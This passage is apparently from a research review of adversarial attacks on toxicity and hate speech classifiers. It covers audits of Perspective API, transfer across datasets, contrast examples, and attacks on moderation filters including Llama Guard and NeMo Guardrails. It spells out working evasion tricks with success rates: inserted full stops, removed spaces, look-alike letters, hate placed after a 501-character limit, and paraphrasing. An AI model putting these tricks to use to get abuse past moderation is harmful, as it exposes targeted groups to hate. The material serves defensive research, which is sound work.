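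Discover-Adapt reached 5.0% at best, which may be too high. PaLM 2 also classified the comments by category, with 84% accuracy for identity attacks on a balanced test. If it mislabeled 16% of the other comments as identity attacks, about 3.5% (16% of the 21.6% that evaded Perspective) would be counted as discoveries by mistake. The success measure also assumes that rewritten comments are still toxic, which is doubtful because the method may negate or delete parts of them.

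The category was missing only from the program's starting comments, and nobody retrained Perspective without it. The experiment therefore measures how well attack programs produce new kinds of attack, not how well a classifier handles a category absent from its training data. PaLM 2 is also old, and current models would probably do better. Still, the results suggest that a large number of machine-made attacks can contain very little variety. Lal and colleagues conclude that such methods still need a lot of human help.

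### Results by direction

The most obvious experiment would be to train a classifier on several rounds of human attacks and then attack it with an automatic recipe such as TextBugger or ToxicTrap. Dinan's and Vidgen's teams tested their retrained classifiers on human-written text, so their results don't show whether this training protects against machine-made attacks. It might help against spelling attacks, since Vidgen's annotators used some disguised spellings and the later classifier handled emoji inside slurs fairly well. But Le's team trained a classifier on real human misspellings, and it remained vulnerable once the attacker could add machine-made ones. Most sentences from the human rounds also contain no misspellings for a classifier to learn from.

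| Direction | Training data | Test attack | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human to human | Spellings from news comments | Human spellings placed by a program | Attack success fell from 75% to 35% |
| Human to human and machine | Spellings from news comments | Human spellings and TextBugger combined | Attack success fell from 89% to 70% |
| Machine to human | Common and synthetic misspellings (spelling corrector) | Human spellings placed by a program | Attack success fell by 12 points on BERT and 3 on RoBERTa |
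| Machine to human | ToxiGen statements | Sentences by Vidgen's annotators | AUC rose from 0.47 to 0.66 (HateBERT) and from 0.49 to 0.54 (RoBERTa) |
| Machine to machine | DeepWordBug's letter changes | Synonym swaps by TextFooler and PWWS | Limited protection, even with more training examples |
| Human to machine | Sentences from Dinan's or Vidgen's rounds | Automatic recipes | Not measured by either team |

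## Tests across platforms, datasets and targets of hate

Most of the experiments so far trained and attacked each classifier on text from a single dataset. Moving a classifier from Wikipedia to a social network changes the writers, the topics and the targets of hate, even if nobody is trying to evade detection.

Comparing attack success rates across platforms, datasets or targets of hate can mislead, because the rate counts only toxic texts that the classifier caught before the attack. Suppose a classifier catches 80 of 100 toxic comments on its original platform, and an attack hides 40 of them. On a new platform, the classifier catches only 30 of 100, and the same attack hides 10. The attack success rate falls from 50% to 33%, even though the number of toxic comments caught under attack also falls, from 40 to 20.

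### Ordinary transfer between datasets

Gröndahl and colleagues tested classifiers on datasets the classifiers had not been trained on. Besides Wikipedia comments and the Davidson tweets, they used about 16,000 tweets labelled racist, sexist or neither (the Waseem dataset), and a small set of tweets about refugees and Muslims. The scores are macro F1, and those in bold are for the dataset the classifier was trained on. The last two rows are calculated from the share of hateful text in each dataset.

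| Trained on | Wikipedia | Davidson | Waseem | Refugees and Muslims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia (logistic regression) | **0.86** | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Davidson (neural network) | 0.11 | **0.70** | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Waseem (neural network) | 0.14 | 0.28 | **0.83** | 0.44 |
| Refugees and Muslims (neural network) | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.50 | **0.81** |
| *Flags nothing* | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
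| *Flags everything* | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

The Waseem network scored 0.83 on tweets like those it was trained on and 0.14 on Wikipedia comments. The same type of network scored 0.87 on Wikipedia comments when trained on them, so the architecture did not cause the low score.

The networks' scores on Wikipedia are close to what a classifier would get by flagging everything, while many of the other scores are close to what it would get by flagging nothing. If the test set had the same mix as the whole dataset, a score of 0.14 means the network flagged more than 80% of the ordinary comments. The Wikipedia comments averaged 84 words and the tweets 20, which may have led networks trained only on tweets to misclassify the comments. Accidentally swapping the two labels in the test would also produce scores this low, so the Wikipedia column deserves some caution.

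### Labels, vocabulary, topics and authors

Part of the loss arises because datasets define their labels differently. When Gröndahl and colleagues ran the classifiers on Davidson tweets that are offensive but not hateful, the Wikipedia model flagged 60% of them and the Waseem network 77%. These are mistakes by Davidson's definition, but the Wikipedia model was trained to detect personal attacks, which some of the tweets presumably are. Yin and Zubiaga (2021), in *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, reviewed a dozen studies of this kind and found that broad labels such as "toxic" and "offensive" generalise better across datasets than "hate speech".

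Unfamiliar vocabulary also hurts transfer. The network trained on tweets about refugees and Muslims flagged only 11% of the offensive tweets, because over 40% of the words in an average tweet were missing from its vocabulary and it had learned to treat unknown words as a sign of harmless text. Misspelling an insult would probably have got it past the network too, so in this case poor transfer and poor robustness had the same cause. Yin and Zubiaga cite an analysis in which rare or unknown words occurred in 30% of the toxic Wikipedia comments and 43% of the toxic tweets that classifiers missed.

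A dataset can also overrepresent a few topics or authors. In the Waseem dataset, "football" and "announcer" are among the words most closely associated with hate. Two users wrote 65% of the hateful tweets, and their tweets appear in both the training and test sets. A model can therefore score well by learning how two people write, much as the models in Vidgen's experiment learned the habits of individual annotators.

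BERT seems to hold up better than older networks. According to the review, its macro F1 fell by 2 to 30 points across four datasets, while older networks often lost more than 30. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the platform, which would require comments from two sites on the same topics, labelled by the same annotators.

### Training on many datasets

Developers can now train one model on most of the public data. In *From Specialization to Generalization*, Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3, a four-billion-parameter language model, on about 650,000 examples from 36 English datasets. They trained nine more versions, each leaving out the training data from one of their nine test datasets. The first row below gives their averages. The other two rows split the 17 tasks into those that only require deciding whether a text is hateful, sexist or offensive, and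 all the rest.

| Tasks | No fine-tuning | Trained without the test dataset | Trained on all 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 50.4 | 56.4 | 70.3 |
| Five yes-or-no tasks | 67.4 | 73.2 | 78.2 |
| The other twelve | 43.3 | 49.4 | 67.0 |

Leaving the test dataset out of training lowered scores by 14 points on average, but by only 5 on the yes-or-no tasks. In most of the other tasks, the model has to sort texts into a dataset's own categories, mark the toxic words or rewrite the text. Much of the average drop therefore seems to come from unfamiliar labels and tasks, and less from unfamiliar kinds of hate. The drop on yes-or-no tasks may be larger than 5 points on a new platform, because most of the held-out datasets and much of the training data came from Twitter.

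After full training on English, the model did worse than the untuned one on hate speech in other languages. On the multilingual versions of HateCheck, it did worst on Arabic and Hindi. It classified harmless cases almost perfectly in every language, so most of its errors were hate speech it failed to detect. A version trained on only 1,000 examples from each dataset generally did better on HateCheck.

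*PersonaHate* (2026) still describes poor transfer as a common failure of hate speech detectors. It trains classifiers on hate speech that a program generates using invented personas. The best of these classifiers have F1 scores above 70% on three of four other datasets. All the classifiers did well on only one of the four, which was itself generated by language models.

### Contrast examples and transfer

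Contrast examples, also called counterfactually augmented data, might help classifiers perform better on new datasets. Vidgen's annotators made them by changing a text just enough to flip its label. The two versions share a topic, a style and most of their words, so a model can't use these to tell the versions apart.

Samory, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Call me sexist, but*, asked crowdworkers to make sexist tweets non-sexist with as few edits as possible. A worker might, for example, change "smart" to "tall" in a claim that women are usually not as smart as men. On one collection of tweets, a logistic regression's F1 score fell from about 90% to less than 70% when the edited tweets replaced the non-sexist half of the test set. The team then retrained the models with edited tweets as a quarter of the training data, keeping its total size the same. The retrained models handled edited tweets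 much better and did no worse on ordinary ones.

The team also tested models on 764 statements from psychological questionnaires, such as "Men are better leaders than women," which are far removed from social media posts. The best model scored 0.63 when its training data included edited tweets and 0.60 when it didn't. Training on the questionnaire statements gave only 0.72, so the task is hard. Samory and colleagues call the 0.63 an out-of-domain result, but they also say that model's training mixture included questionnaire statements, so the score probably overstates how well training on tweets alone would transfer.

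*How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* (Sen, Samory and colleagues, 2021) made a more controlled comparison by training BERT models on equal amounts of data, with contrast examples replacing some of the original texts in one version. The hate speech data came from Vidgen's project, and the outside test used tweets about women and immigrants. The scores are macro F1.

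| Training data | Sexism, own dataset | Sexism, outside dataset | Hate, own dataset | Hate, outside dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original texts only | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| With contrast examples | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.66 |

For sexism, training on contrast examples raised the score on the outside dataset by 10 points. For hate speech, the gap between scores on the two datasets narrowed from 35 to 27 points, but five of those eight points came from a lower score on the model's own dataset. Both hate speech models had trained on texts from Vidgen's annotators, so the comparison measures the effect of the contrast examples, not of human-written attacks in general.

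The hate speech model trained with contrast examples transferred better to new data, but it was not more robust to attack. When the team replaced words in the test texts with synonyms, the model trained on original texts dropped from a score of 0.98 to 0.96, and the model with contrast examples dropped from 0.93 to 0.85. Sen and colleagues conclude that contrast examples neither help nor hurt against such changes. That fits their results on sexism, where the scores fell by 6 and 4 points, but not those on hate speech. Contrast examples teach a model that a single word can reverse the label, which may also make it too sensitive to a clumsy synonym. The team swapped synonyms only in texts from the models' own dataset, so the experiment doesn't show how either model would perform if the outside tweets were attacked.

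### Human and machine edits

Writing contrast examples by hand is slow, so *People Make Better Edits* (Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2023) compares human edits with those of three programs. The researchers trained RoBERTa on equal amounts of data and tested it on several outside datasets. Human edits worked best for hate speech, and ChatGPT's came close. For sexism, a mixture of human and machine edits worked best.

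Edits by Flan-T5 and by Polyjuice, the GPT-2 program from Lal's experiment, worked poorly. Polyjuice changed a complaint about "female engineering teachers" into one about "female managers teachers", which is no less sexist. The team nevertheless labelled it non-sexist in the training data, because they assumed that every edit had flipped the label. According to Polyjuice's developers, its edits leave the label unchanged 40–63% of the time, depending on the task. Zhu's team found that wrong labels did little harm when they affected about one text in ten, but that finding may not hold when they affect about half.

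### Which edits raise false alarms

Contrast examples can lead a classifier to flag harmless texts that mention a group. Suppose an annotator changes an insult about immigrants into the same insult about "my brother". The second version isn't hate speech, and the two differ only in their target. A classifier trained on such pairs can learn to treat the word "immigrants" itself as a sign of hate.

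Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, tested for this on HateCheck and on outside tweets that contain group names or gendered words. The table gives their BERT results. Balanced accuracy is calculated from the other two columns.

| Test | Training data | False alarms | Misses | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, tweets with group names | Original only | 36% | 44% | 60% |
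| | With contrast examples | 43% | 24% | 66.5% |
| Sexism, tweets with gendered words | Original only | 16% | 64% | 60% |
| | With contrast examples | 37% | 33% | 65% |
| Hate, HateCheck | Original only | 24% | 35% | 70.5% |
| | With contrast examples | 8% | 13% | 89.5% |
| Sexism, HateCheck cases about women | Original only | 32% | 57% | 55.5% |
| | With contrast examples | 49% | 41% | 55% |

On the tweets, the models with contrast examples missed far fewer hateful or sexist texts but flagged more harmless ones. Balanced accuracy rose by 5 to 6.5 points, so the models did learn something, but they missed fewer texts partly because they flagged more text overall. On the HateCheck cases about women, the sexism model only exchanged one kind of error for the other.

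The hate speech model improved greatly on HateCheck, with fewer false positives and false negatives. HateCheck is the least independent of the four tests because the training data came from Vidgen's project, which involved some of the same people and known tricks.

The effect of training on edited examples depends on the kind of edit. For sexism, edits that changed a gendered word raised the score on outside data more than other edits did. They made up 79% of the sexism edits, which may explain why false alarms on tweets with gendered words more than doubled. For hate speech, a mixture of edits worked better on outside data than changes to group names alone. Sen and colleagues found that training only on edits to group names produced the most false alarms in hate speech detection, and that adding other edits, such as inserted negation, reduced them without lowering F1. Developers who use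 contrast examples should therefore include pairs in which both versions name the same group and only one is hateful.

### Targets missing from the adversarial training data

A classifier may resist disguised hate against women but miss the same disguises in hate against disabled people. To test this directly, researchers would remove every adversarial training example about one group, train the classifier and then attack it with hateful texts about that group. They would also need to compare it with a second classifier, trained on the same number of adversarial examples but including some about that group, to check whether the group is simply harder to classify. Testing harmless texts about the group would show whether the classifier only seems robust because it flags every mention of the group.

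None of the contrast-example experiments above removes a single group in this way. The nearest evidence comes from ordinary transfer tests. In the table by Gröndahl and colleagues, the network trained on racist and sexist tweets scored 0.44 on hate against refugees and Muslims, no better than flagging nothing. The score in the other direction was 0.50, slightly better than flagging nothing. But those datasets also differ in size, labels and vocabulary, so the change of target may explain only part of the failure.

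Some labels make this problem worse. Yin and Zubiaga point out that the guidelines for one widely used Twitter dataset count text as hateful only if it targets women or immigrants. If the training data includes attacks on other groups, they are labeled "not hateful", and a model can learn to classify such attacks as harmless. Contrast examples could have a similar effect. If the hateful version names a familiar group and the harmless one names something else, the model may treat text about an unfamiliar group more like the harmless version.

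Mou and Lee (2024), in *An Effective, Robust and Fairness-aware Hate Speech Detection Framework*, use a training method that pushes the other way. During training, their program swaps the name of one group for another, for instance "lesbian" for "homosexual", and penalises the classifier if its scores change:

$$L_{\text{gap}} = \sum_{k}|\hat{y}_k-\hat{y}'_k|$$

Here $\hat{y}_k$ and $\hat{y}'_k$ are the probabilities that the classifier gives to label $k$ before and after the swap. The classifier learns to make the same prediction regardless of which group a text attacks, so what it learns about one group should apply to others. However, the method directly covers only groups on the developers' list, and some swaps change the text's meaning. For example, a stereotype about one religion may make no sense when applied to another.

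### How recovery from an attack varies by group

Furniturewala and Zubiaga broke down their results by target, with about 20 groups in Jigsaw and 13 in ToxiGen. They measured how much accuracy recovered after switching off attention heads, rather than after adversarial training. In an earlier version of the study, they switched off the head whose removal helped most for each group. This raised accuracy on attacked ToxiGen statements by about 51 percentage points for statements about women and 30 for those about Muslims.

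They also found heads that mattered only for particular groups. Most heads in BERT's tenth layer (layer 9 when counting from zero) made the ToxiGen classifier vulnerable only on statements about Asian and Mexican people. In the Jigsaw classifier, one head had this effect only on comments about bisexual people. If the weaknesses for different groups do lie in different parts of the network, fixing one group's may do little for another's.

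But the differences may be partly due to chance. Picking the best of BERT's 144 heads for each group favours lucky results, especially for groups with few texts. With only 30 texts about a group, the 95% margin of error on an accuracy near 50% is about 18 points either way, even before this selection.

The mix of toxic and benign texts also matters. The calculation used earlier for the two-head defence gives BERT a gain of about 13 points on attacked toxic statements in ToxiGen and about 34 on attacked benign ones. A group with more benign statements among its attacked texts would therefore seem to recover better, even if the defence worked equally well for every group. This could explain some of the 21-point difference between women and Muslims, but probably not all of it, since the mix alone would produce a difference that large only if one group's attacked texts were all toxic and the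 other's all benign. Separate figures for toxic and benign texts in each group would show how much of the difference comes from the mix.

### Three kinds of transfer to a new platform

People sometimes treat evidence that a classifier works on new data as evidence that it will resist attacks there. To keep these apart, let $R_m(d,a)$ be the recall of model $m$ on platform $d$ under attack $a$, with the threshold set so that every model has the same false alarm rate. The benefit of adversarial training is

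$$G(d,a) = R_{\text{adv}}(d,a) - R_{\text{ord}}(d,a)$$

where "adv" is the adversarially trained model and "ord" is one with ordinary training. If a developer trains on platform $d$ with attack $a$, and then moves to platform $d'$ where people use attack $a'$, there are three separate questions:

| Question | Quantity | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Does accuracy carry over to the new platform? | $R_m(d',\text{no attack})$ | Many tests, usually with a change of labels too |
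| Does robustness to the known attack carry over? | $G(d',a)$ | A few partial tests |
| Does robustness to a new attack carry over? | $G(d',a')$ | Indirect evidence |

The misspelling experiment by Le's team comes fairly close to answering the second question. Training on misspellings from news comments made BERT harder to fool on text from other sources. But the classifiers had presumably also trained on ordinary texts from the datasets under attack, so the platform wasn't new to them.

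Samory and colleagues trained classifiers on edited tweets from some collections and tested them on edited tweets from others. Classifiers trained on a mixture of all the sources, including edited examples, performed best on average. However, these edits make sexist text harmless, whereas someone evading a moderator wants the text to stay abusive.

Mou and Lee trained a classifier on altered texts from Twitter, a white supremacist forum and Wikipedia, and report up to 3.1% better performance under attack than the best of eight competing methods. They pooled the data from all three platforms, so the result doesn't show whether the classifier would resist attacks on a platform absent from its training data. They could have tested this with the same data by leaving the forum out of training and then attacking the classifier on forum posts.

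The closest evidence on the third question comes from Hartvigsen's team, which trained classifiers on machine-written hate and tested them on sentences written by Vidgen's annotators. Both the source and the style of attack were new to the classifiers, and the training helped only a little. However, neither dataset comes from a real platform, and their definitions of hate differ. A better experiment could, for example, train a classifier on Wikipedia comments with typos and test it on social network posts with added words or rephrased insults. It would also have to report accuracy on unaltered posts from the same network, because if the classifier already misses most hate there, the attacks would reveal little about its robustness.

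### Who bears the errors

Missed hate mainly harms the people it attacks, and false alarms can harm the same people by hiding their harmless posts. Members of a group often name it when they talk about their own lives or report abuse, so a classifier that reacts to the group's name may hide those posts and still miss disguised insults against the group.

The measured error rates for sexism give an idea of the scale. Yin and Zubiaga put hateful and offensive posts together at generally less than 3% of social media content. Suppose 30 of 1,000 tweets with gendered words are sexist, and the error rates are those of the two BERT models above:

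| Training data | Sexist tweets caught | Sexist tweets missed | Harmless tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 11 | 19 | 155 |
| With contrast examples | 20 | 10 | 359 |

The contrast examples help catch about nine more sexist tweets and cause about 204 more false alarms, or roughly 22 for each extra sexist tweet caught. The real number of false alarms may be lower because an ordinary sample would probably contain more obviously harmless tweets than this test set did. Macro F1 nevertheless rose from 0.57 to 0.65 on the test set, where about half the tweets were sexist, so a developer looking only at that score would have seen a clear improvement.

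An average detection rate can also hide differences between target groups. Suppose 90 of 100 attacked hateful posts are about one group and 10 are about another. A classifier that catches 80% of the first and 20% of the second catches 74 posts in total. If retraining raises the first figure to 90% and lowers the second to zero, the total rises to 81, even though the classifier now misses every post about the smaller group. Attackers who target that group can discover this by seeing that their posts get through.

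## What audits of deployed moderation systems show

In most experiments so far, researchers trained the classifiers themselves, so they knew which attacks the training data contained. Companies rarely disclose this for the moderation services they run. Outsiders can still send altered texts to a service, check the scores, and repeat the test later to see whether the service has improved. Researchers have done this with Perspective API since its launch in 2017.

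### Perspective in 2017 and 2018

In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (2017), Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues altered the insulting words in nine abusive phrases from Perspective's demonstration website. They doubled or swapped letters, put full stops inside words or spaced the letters out. The average toxicity score fell from 0.85 to 0.14. An alteration that worked on a word in one phrase was likely to work on the same word in others, so an attacker could compile a dictionary of altered spellings.

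Adding "not" to the original phrases made most of them harmless, but Perspective still gave the negated phrases an average toxicity score of 0.76. It scored "It's not stupid and wrong" at 0.83 and the misspelled "It's stuipd and wrong" at 0.17.

CJ Adams, Jigsaw's project manager for Perspective, welcomed the study. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Typos are kryptonite to Alphabet's anti-trolling API* (2017), he said the model only detects patterns similar to toxic examples it has seen. Users could submit corrections, which Jigsaw would use to improve it.

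In 2018, Gröndahl and colleagues rescored the nine phrases with the same alterations. They also tried their own attack, which removes all spaces and adds the word "love".

| Altered words | Altered, 2017 | Unaltered, 2018 | Altered, 2018 | Joined, with "love", 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| idiiot | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.35 |
| idiiots, nationaalists, l.ies | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| stuipd | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.35 |
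| i.diots, un.educated | 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.37 |
| S c r e w | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| id.iots | 0.12 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| mo.ron | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| st.upid, ig.norant | 0.11 | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| st.upid | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.37 |

The altered phrases now averaged 0.72. Scores for the unaltered phrases had also risen, from 0.85 to 0.94, so a small part of the improvement may be a general rise in scores. In the three phrases with doubled or swapped letters, the alterations now lowered the score by at most 0.06 points, but in the five where full stops were the only change, they still lowered it by between 0.19 and 0.54.

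Gröndahl and colleagues concluded that Jigsaw had updated Perspective, but they couldn't tell how. If Jigsaw had added a rule that deletes full stops inside words, "st.upid" would have scored 0.92, the same as "stupid", but it scored 0.38. A spell-checker that corrected "stuipd" would have produced a score of 0.88, but the actual score was 0.82. These scores make a retrained or replaced model more likely than a simple cleaning rule, though Jigsaw could have combined the two.

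Even if Jigsaw did retrain the model, the nine phrases are a poor test of what it learned. They had been public for over a year, and anyone could have submitted them as corrections, so the new model may have trained on these exact texts, making them easier than held-out examples. Testing new misspellings of the same insults, and the same misspellings of other insults, would have shown whether the model had learned anything more general.

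Eight of the nine scores in the last column lie between 0.35 and 0.37. Hosseini and colleagues found in 2017 that Perspective gave most random or misspelled words a score of 0.34. The 2018 model therefore probably treated each joined comment as one unknown word and returned a near-default score, in which case "love" made little difference. Perspective labelled anything below 0.40 as unlikely to be toxic, so text the model did not recognise counted as harmless. A site could have lowered its threshold to 0.34, but it would then presumably also have flagged friendly comments written without spaces.

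### Later tests of Perspective

*All You Need is "Leet"* appeared in 2025 but, judging by its web references, seems to describe tests from about spring 2019. By then, Hosseini's altered phrases received high scores. The paper then reports tests of new alterations on 20,705 tweets, most of which Perspective rated as toxic (above 0.66).

| Alteration | Share of all tweets that left the toxic range |
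|---|---|
| Two letters swapped in each of the two most toxic words | 31.2% |
| Invisible characters inside the most toxic word | 46.9% |
| Look-alike letters in three words | 57.2% |
| Underscores instead of spaces | 78.5% |
| All spaces removed | 79.8% |

The published typos had stopped working, but new typos still worked on nearly a third of the tweets. This would make sense if Jigsaw had fixed specific examples and only somewhat improved the model's handling of typos in general. The comparison is rough because the texts differ and a tweet whose score fell only from 0.67 to 0.65 counts as a success. Removing the spaces between words, an attack Gröndahl and colleagues had publicised the year before, still worked on most tweets, even without adding the word "love".

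AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays as "toxic"*, an undated article apparently from 2020, describes another audit. Replacing the "d" in "stupid" with a similar-looking Roman numeral lowered the toxicity score of "Your comment is stupid and wrong" from 0.93 to 0.24. Inserting a raised dot in "idiots" also lowered the score sharply, although the same trick with a full stop had been publicly known since 2017. Google didn't answer AlgorithmWatch's questions.

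The 2022 experiment by Le's team fits the same pattern. Perspective performed much better on text with randomly placed human misspellings than on text altered by a program that searched for the most damaging ones.

Some attacks don't depend on what the model has learned. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, cite a 2023 finding that Perspective API scored only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit missing from its published documentation. An insult after 501 harmless characters would not have reached the model, so adversarial training could not have helped the model catch it. Because audits test the whole service, a failure they find may come from a part that retraining doesn't change.

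### False alarms that outlasted the typos

Jigsaw seems to have made less progress on harmless text. In 2018, Gröndahl and colleagues added a swear word to "You are great" and the toxicity score rose from 0.03 to 0.82. AlgorithmWatch found that "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" scored 0.32, while the same sentence with "a French man" scored 0.03. A harmless sentence ending "as a gay man" scored 0.30 in English, but 0.71 in German and 0.05 in French.

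Alexiou and Mertoguno (2026) reexamined negation in *Not-in-Perspective* and report that Perspective had not significantly improved since 2017. In their example, the words "not an idiot" scored 0.93. They don't give the date of their test, and most of their sources are several years old, so the result may not describe the service in 2026.

They consider adversarial training impractical here because "not" can precede so many words and phrases. They propose a program that splits a comment into segments and replaces the score $s$ of a toxic negated segment with $1-s$. One version then averages the segment scores, weighted by segment length. This lowers the score of a comment about climate change that ends "you are not an idiot" to 0.11.

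A fixed rule that lowers the toxicity score of sentences containing a negation can create a new weakness. It might lower the score of "You are not just an idiot but a liar," which is still an insult. Training on contrast examples should be less prone to this problem.

The negation result also suggests that the updates were selective. Hosseini and colleagues published the misspellings and the negated phrases in the same paper, so Jigsaw learned of both at the same time. The misspellings scored high within two years, but similar negated phrases apparently still caused false alarms. Jigsaw may have given the misspellings priority, or negation may be harder to learn from a few corrections.

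### The character-level successor

*A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a replacement model that Jigsaw developed with Google Research. The model reads a comment as bytes, the units in which computers store characters, and learns how to group them. It therefore has no fixed vocabulary that could lack a misspelled word.

To test the models, the team replaced letters in news-site comments with substitutes, such as "4" or "@" for "a", or deleted vowels. They altered both toxic and benign comments, replacing each letter with a probability between 0% and 50%, and compared the models by AUC.

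Without additional training on altered text, the new model beat the older Perspective and two other multilingual models at every level of alteration above zero. All four got worse as more letters were altered. The team then fine-tuned the new model on comments with 30% of the letters replaced, and its AUC returned to 0.860, the same as on ordinary text. A rival model that uses word fragments recovered to 0.845, 0.021 below its own AUC on ordinary text.

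The recovery after fine-tuning concerns held-out examples, because training and testing used the same list of substitutes. The advantage before fine-tuning is closer to a test on a held-out attack family, but Lees and colleagues write that the models "rarely" saw such text in training, so some may have been present. Reading characters seems to have helped with spelling that was at least uncommon in the training data, as it did for the simple character-based classifiers in Gröndahl's experiments.

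The new model improved less on the older Perspective when the platform and the labelling definition changed. On tweets labelled for hate against women or immigrants, it had a macro F1 of 53.3 without further training, and a larger version had 55.1, compared with 52.0 for the older Perspective.

Jigsaw launched the larger version on December 9, 2021, for ten languages that Perspective had not covered. English and the other existing languages kept their old models, and Jigsaw planned to move them to the new one over time. An English phrase that gets past Perspective in a later audit is therefore not necessarily evidence against the character-level model.

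### Updates that outsiders cannot see

Hartmann and colleagues surveyed 241 papers that use or study Perspective. They criticise Jigsaw for retraining the model without publicly recording the changes or letting users stay on a fixed version. Jigsaw announced some updates in an online group but warned that it couldn't announce them all. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) also warns against comparing results from different dates.

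RealToxicityPrompts is a collection of sentence openings that researchers use to test whether language models produce toxic text. Hartmann and colleagues report that when researchers rescored it with a later version of Perspective, about 10,000 openings changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 changed the other way. The number labelled toxic fell by 49%.

Such a shift can easily distort a repeated attack test. An altered comment that scored 0.55 before the update might score 0.45 afterwards. With a threshold of 0.5, the attack would seem to have become more effective, even though the unaltered comment's score may have fallen just as much. Testers can guard against this by scoring the original texts on the same day as the altered ones, as Gröndahl and colleagues did.

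A harder problem is that an audit's test texts may end up in the training data. Lees and colleagues pretrained their model partly on about 4.6 billion messages, which included texts that customers had sent to Perspective. They took the texts for their labelled training set from the same traffic. Customers could opt out of storage, but if auditors didn't, an attack that was new to the model in one audit may have been in its training data by the next. Outsiders can't check this, so they can't know which of the five meanings of "unseen" a repeated test measures.

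Researchers won't be able to audit Perspective after the service closes in December 2026, and Jigsaw stopped taking requests for new access in February. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these to study how the model treated those texts, but not how it would have scored newly altered ones.

### Four filters on the same altered texts

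Zhu and colleagues departed from the repeated audits of Perspective by sending one large collection of altered texts to four filters. They had created the texts by attacking their own classifiers, so this is a static test. The filters were the detoxify classifier, OpenAI's moderation service, Llama Guard, and NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding safety checks to chatbots, which relied on GPT-3.5-turbo in this test.

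The table gives the results for Jigsaw comments. Balanced accuracy is calculated from the two columns before it.

| Filter and version | Misses, unaltered | Misses, altered | False alarms, altered | Balanced accuracy, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo Guardrails (GPT-3.5-turbo) | Not reported | 8.94% | 60.30% | 65.4% |
| OpenAI (text-moderation-007) | 24.10% | 21.68% | 33.40% | 72.5% |
| detoxify (unbiased version) | 9.14% | 36.20% | 81.27% | 41.3% |
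| Llama Guard (first version, 7B) | 43.83% | 77.22% | 3.49% | 59.6% |

NeMo Guardrails missed the fewest toxic texts, so Zhu and colleagues call it the best performer. But it also flagged 60% of the benign texts, and OpenAI's service had higher balanced accuracy. The benign texts had been selected to cause false alarms, so a website would see far fewer of them.

Llama Guard missed 77% of the altered toxic comments, but it also missed 44% of the unaltered ones. Part of the reason may be that it defines unsafe text narrowly, as Llama Guard 2 does. Detoxify detected ordinary toxic comments well but did worse than chance on the altered texts. Its developers trained it on Jigsaw's public comments, which Zhu and colleagues also used to train two of the three classifiers they attacked, so it probably shares some of those classifiers' weaknesses.

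OpenAI's service missed slightly fewer altered texts than unaltered ones, but this comparison could hide a real effect of the alterations. Attacks start only from comments that the attacked classifier had caught, so the altered set probably contains more blatant abuse. On tweets, the service's miss rate rose from 24.86% for unaltered texts to 36.41% for altered ones.

All four results are for old versions. Furniturewala and Zubiaga's results for Llama Guard 2 can't show whether it is more robust than the first version, because the two were tested with different attacks and different texts.

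The developers of these services may or may not have used adversarial training. OpenAI's low miss rate on synonym swaps, for example, would be evidence of transfer to a new attack if its model was not trained on them, but only of robustness to a familiar attack if it was.

### Attacks on hate written by language models

*HateBench* tested eight detectors on 7,838 texts that six language models wrote about 34 groups of people. Three of the researchers labelled the texts by hand. Without any attack, the detectors did fairly well; OpenAI's moderation service had an F1 score of 0.852 and Perspective had 0.821.

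Scores were much lower on text from GPT-4 than on text from GPT-3.5. Perspective's F1 score fell from 0.878 to 0.621, largely because of false alarms, as its accuracy on non-hateful texts fell from 81.5% to 46.3%. GPT-4 used profanity in 53% of its non-hateful texts, compared with 17% for GPT-3.5. Nobody had altered these texts to fool Perspective, so changing the model that generated them was enough to lower its accuracy.

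The team then attacked three detectors (Perspective, OpenAI's service and a public model called TweetHate) with 120 hateful texts that all three had caught. The attacks were adaptive: the programs responded to each detector's scores. The ranges in the table cover all three detectors. The last column gives the share of successful texts that human judges found as hateful as the originals.

| What the program altered | Success rate | Average queries | Still equally hateful |
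|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 73–78% | 82–126 | 76–88% |
| Characters and words | 78–85% | 131–194 | 85–100% |
| Words | 88–98% | 207–504 | 71–93% |
| Whole text, paraphrased | 82–94% | 11–19 | 35–44% |

Paraphrasing evaded Perspective in 82.4% of attempts, but only 34.8% of the texts that evaded it were still as hateful as the originals. About 29% of all attempts therefore both evaded detection and stayed equally hateful. The paraphraser often removed the hate itself as well as the signs of it. The last two percentages are imprecise because the judges checked no more than 30 texts for each combination of attack and detector.

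Word-level attacks also changed the meaning of the text, though to a lesser extent, mostly because the program replaced the name of the targeted group. When the researchers prevented this, the strongest word-level attack still succeeded 85–96% of the time, and 95–100% of the results were as hateful as the originals. Changes in meaning therefore don't account for the classifiers' failures.

Because these attacks take many queries, a website could defend against them without relying on the classifier, by noticing when someone submits a hundred versions of the same text. Hosseini and colleagues had already suggested temporarily blocking users who repeatedly fail to get a post through. An attacker can avoid this by practising on a local imitation of the classifier. In *HateBench*, this cut the number of queries to the real classifier to one per text, but also cut the success rate to between 21%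 and 50%.

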